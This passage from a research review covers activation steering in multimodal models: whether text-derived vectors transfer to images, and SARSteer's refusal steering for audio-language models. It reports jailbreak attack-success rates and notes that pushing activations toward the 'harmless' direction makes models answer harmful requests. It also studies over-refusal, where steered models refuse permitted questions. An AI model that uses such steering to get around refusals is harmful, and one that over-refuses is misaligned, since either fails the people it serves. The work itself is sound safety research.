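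These examples are selected, but they show that a vector can transfer to another modality and still have a different effect there. The vector carries associations the model has learned, and a researcher who checks only the intended effect could miss them.

### Separate regions with partly parallel directions

Text and image vectors for the same concept might point the same way for either of two reasons. Happy images could lie close to happy sentences, and sad images to sad sentences. Or images and sentences could occupy separate regions that have a similar internal layout.

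Zeng and colleagues found that in UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image was 53 times farther from the average happy sentence than from the average sad image. Across the eight concepts, this ratio ranged from 7 to 53. Yet the happy–sad vectors from images and from text had a cosine similarity of 0.47, about 30 times the typical value for random directions.

The ratio of 53 overstates the modality gap. The happy and sad images were copies of the same pictures with small edits, so their average activations were bound to be close, particularly after averaging over every image token. Modality still clearly separates the activations far more than emotion does.

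The same separation appeared in Emu3.5 and Liquid, with ratios of 203 and 210 for emotion, even though their image tokens don't come from an encoder trained to match images with text.

If the gap were only a constant offset, the text and image vectors would have a cosine of 1. Their cosine of 0.47, an angle of about 62 degrees, means they have much more in common than chance would produce, but each also has a large part that the other lacks. Some of the difference may be due to the method, because the text vectors come from the last word of a short sentence and the image vectors from an average over a whole picture.

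The next table compares the two vectors in UniAR's middle layers with how well the text vector steered images there.

| Concept | Cosine of text and image vectors | Text-to-image recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 1.05 |
| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Depth | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 |
| Left or right | −0.02 | 0.07 |

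Vectors with higher cosine similarity tended to transfer better, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across all three layer ranges, excluding left and right. But vectors with low similarity could also transfer. The text and image vectors for size were nearly at right angles, yet the text vector recovered 73% of the effect. This was typical of the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid. Every cosine in their middle layers was below 0.1 except for colour, yet text vectors steered images about as well as image vectors did. The rank correlation for text-to-image transfer was slightly negative in both models.

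Two nearly unrelated directions can therefore both control the same concept in images. Wollschläger and colleagues similarly found several independent directions that each affect refusal in text models. Another possible reason for the low cosines is that the image vectors are poor estimates. When Zeng and colleagues computed the image vectors for emotion in Emu3.5 and Liquid from two random halves of the pairs, the resulting vectors agreed only moderately. That much noise would lower the cosines, but not to near zero.

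Cosine similarity is therefore limited evidence of whether safety steering transfers. A refusal direction from text is more likely to work on images if it has a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction from images, but it may work even if the similarity is low. In that case, only steering the model will show whether it does.

Text and image activations also differ in length, which further complicates the comparison. In Emu3.5, text activations were about 19 times as long as image activations, whereas image activations were longer at the input of LLaVA-1.5. Adding a vector of fixed length therefore changes the direction of an image activation in Emu3.5 much more than that of a text activation. This is one reason a steering strength chosen for one modality can be wrong for the other.

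### From harmless concepts to refusal

The experiments on harmless concepts show that text vectors can transfer to images despite a very large gap between the modalities, which removes a general objection to using them this way. Developing a safety method from this result would still take several steps.

Zeng and colleagues steered a model as it generated images, whereas a user who asks about a dangerous photograph supplies the image as input. The experiments by Gan and colleagues and by Rajaram and colleagues are closer to that situation, and their evidence for transfer to image tokens is mixed. Zeng and colleagues suggest that safety interventions found on text should carry over to a model's visual abilities. They did not test any such intervention, and it isn't obvious how a refusal vector would affect an image the model is generating.

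Happiness and colour are also properties of what an input shows. Harm usually depends on the request and the picture together, as when a harmless-looking question refers to a dangerous object. Refusal is a property of the model's response, not of the input. A direction for harm might therefore transfer, like the one for chaos, or fail to, like the one for left and right, and we can't tell which from the average over eight concepts.

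The standard of success also differs, since a happiness vector should make every output happier, but a refusal vector is useless if it makes a model refuse every request. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example with image inputs in *Steering to Say No*. They wanted vision-language models to refuse questions outside a chosen set of school subjects. They obtained their vector by comparing activations with and without a refusal such as "Sorry," appended to the input, then trained a small network to apply the change. Without a separate mechanism to protect permitted questions, the steered model refused 95.0% of the forbidden questions and 97.0% of the permitted ones. With the mechanism, it still refused 95.0% of the forbidden questions but only 0.5% of the permitted ones.

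The version that refused nearly everything would count as a complete success by Zeng and colleagues' measure. MARS has the same problem and uses re-centring and a gate to solve it. Testing whether a refusal vector transfers therefore requires harmless inputs from the new modality as well as harmful ones.

### Speech

Audio-language models have the same basic design as vision-language models, with an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder, a connector and a backbone that produces text. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested safety steering in two audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio.

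They converted harmful written questions into speech and paired each with a harmless question in similar words. For instance, they paired a question about making a fake bank statement with one about obtaining an official statement. The written part of each prompt was the same request for detailed steps in answer to the spoken question, so any harmful content was in the audio.

#### Why the vectors from audio failed

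Lin and colleagues first computed two vectors from the model's activations on spoken questions. One was the average for harmless questions minus the average for harmful ones. The other was the average for harmful questions the model refused minus the average for those it answered. They added each vector to the activations while the model generated its reply.

The table gives results, in per cent, for spoken versions of the FigStep questions. The balanced refusal rate is the average of the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless questions not refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 50%. FSD, like AdaShield, is a safety prompt.

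| Method | Qwen2-Audio, attack success | Qwen2-Audio, balanced refusal | Kimi-Audio, attack success | Kimi-Audio, balanced refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.6 | 70.2 | 15.6 | 61.4 |
| Audio vector, harmful to harmless | 84.0 | 60.8 | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| Audio vector, answered to refused | 90.8 | 54.2 | 30.7 | 79.7 |
| AdaShield | 30.0 | 69.8 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| FSD | 12.0 | 63.2 | 19.6 | 61.2 |
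| SARSteer | 10.8 | 80.0 | 10.0 | 88.8 |

Both audio vectors made the models answer more of the harmful questions. Lin and colleagues explain this with two-dimensional plots of Qwen2-Audio's activations. For written questions, the activations for harmful and harmless questions overlapped in early layers and separated in later ones. For spoken questions, they were separate in every layer. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the two groups share no region through which steering could move an activation from one to the other. They conclude that speech activations are unsuitable for safety steering.

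The sign of the first vector suggests a simpler explanation. Adding it moves an activation from the harmful side towards the harmless side. Arditi and colleagues induced refusal by moving activations the opposite way, and according to Zou and colleagues, shifting them towards the harmless side makes models answer harmful requests. If the direction worked as it does on text, adding it should raise attack success, and it did. In Kimi-Audio, balanced refusal also rose, so refusals of harmless questions must have fallen more than refusals of harmful ones. This is more consistent with a push towards answering than with random noise. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it would be a fairer test.

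The second vector's failure is more genuine, because the vector points towards refusal and still raised attack success in both models. The plots don't explain this, because a difference in means doesn't need the two groups to overlap, and clear separation normally makes a direction easier to find. One possible cause is that Lin and colleagues computed the vector at the last input token but added it at every generated token, where activations may represent refusal differently. The vector could also reflect the topics each model happens to refuse.

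#### Taking the refusal signal from text

To compute SARSteer's steering direction, Lin and colleagues appended "I cannot assist with that." to the written part of prompts containing harmful audio, then subtracted the average activation without the sentence from the average with it. The resulting vector $\hat v$ represents the effect of adding a written refusal to a spoken request. Because the inputs included audio, SARSteer, unlike MARS, doesn't test whether a direction computed without the new modality works on it.

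To reduce over-refusal, they also collected activations for 100 harmless spoken questions and found the ten directions along which these varied most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, the final vector is

$$\hat v_\perp=\hat v-UU^\top\hat v$$

which removes the part of the refusal vector that lies along them.

SARSteer lowered attack success in both models and gave the best balanced refusal on these questions. Some prompts prevented more harmful answers than SARSteer, but their balanced refusal was worse. AdaShield, for example, reduced Kimi-Audio's attack success to zero with a balanced refusal rate of 52.6%, close to that of a model that refuses everything. On AirBench, a general test of audio understanding scored from 1 to 10, SARSteer changed the average from 7.43 to 7.53 in Qwen2-Audio and from 7.20 to 7.10 in Kimi-Audio.

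The benefit was less consistent on other questions. Qwen2-Audio already gave few harmful answers to spoken questions from AdvBench. SARSteer reduced the attack success rate from 2.9% to 0.6%, but balanced refusal stayed at about 85%.

Removing the harmless directions mainly helped with over-refusal. Without this step, attack success was similar but balanced refusal was lower. It is not obvious why the step helps, because SARSteer adds the same vector at the same strength to harmful and harmless requests. The projection stops the vector from moving harmless requests along their main directions of variation, but the vector still moves them in other directions.

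Speech would nevertheless be a good setting for testing transfer from text alone, because a recording and a written question can contain exactly the same words, unlike a picture and its caption. Researchers could compute a refusal direction from the written questions, re-centre it using neutral speech, and apply it to recordings of the same questions, both harmful and harmless. If steering failed, missing words could not be the reason, although the model might have misrecognised them. Researchers could check for this by having the model transcribe each recording.
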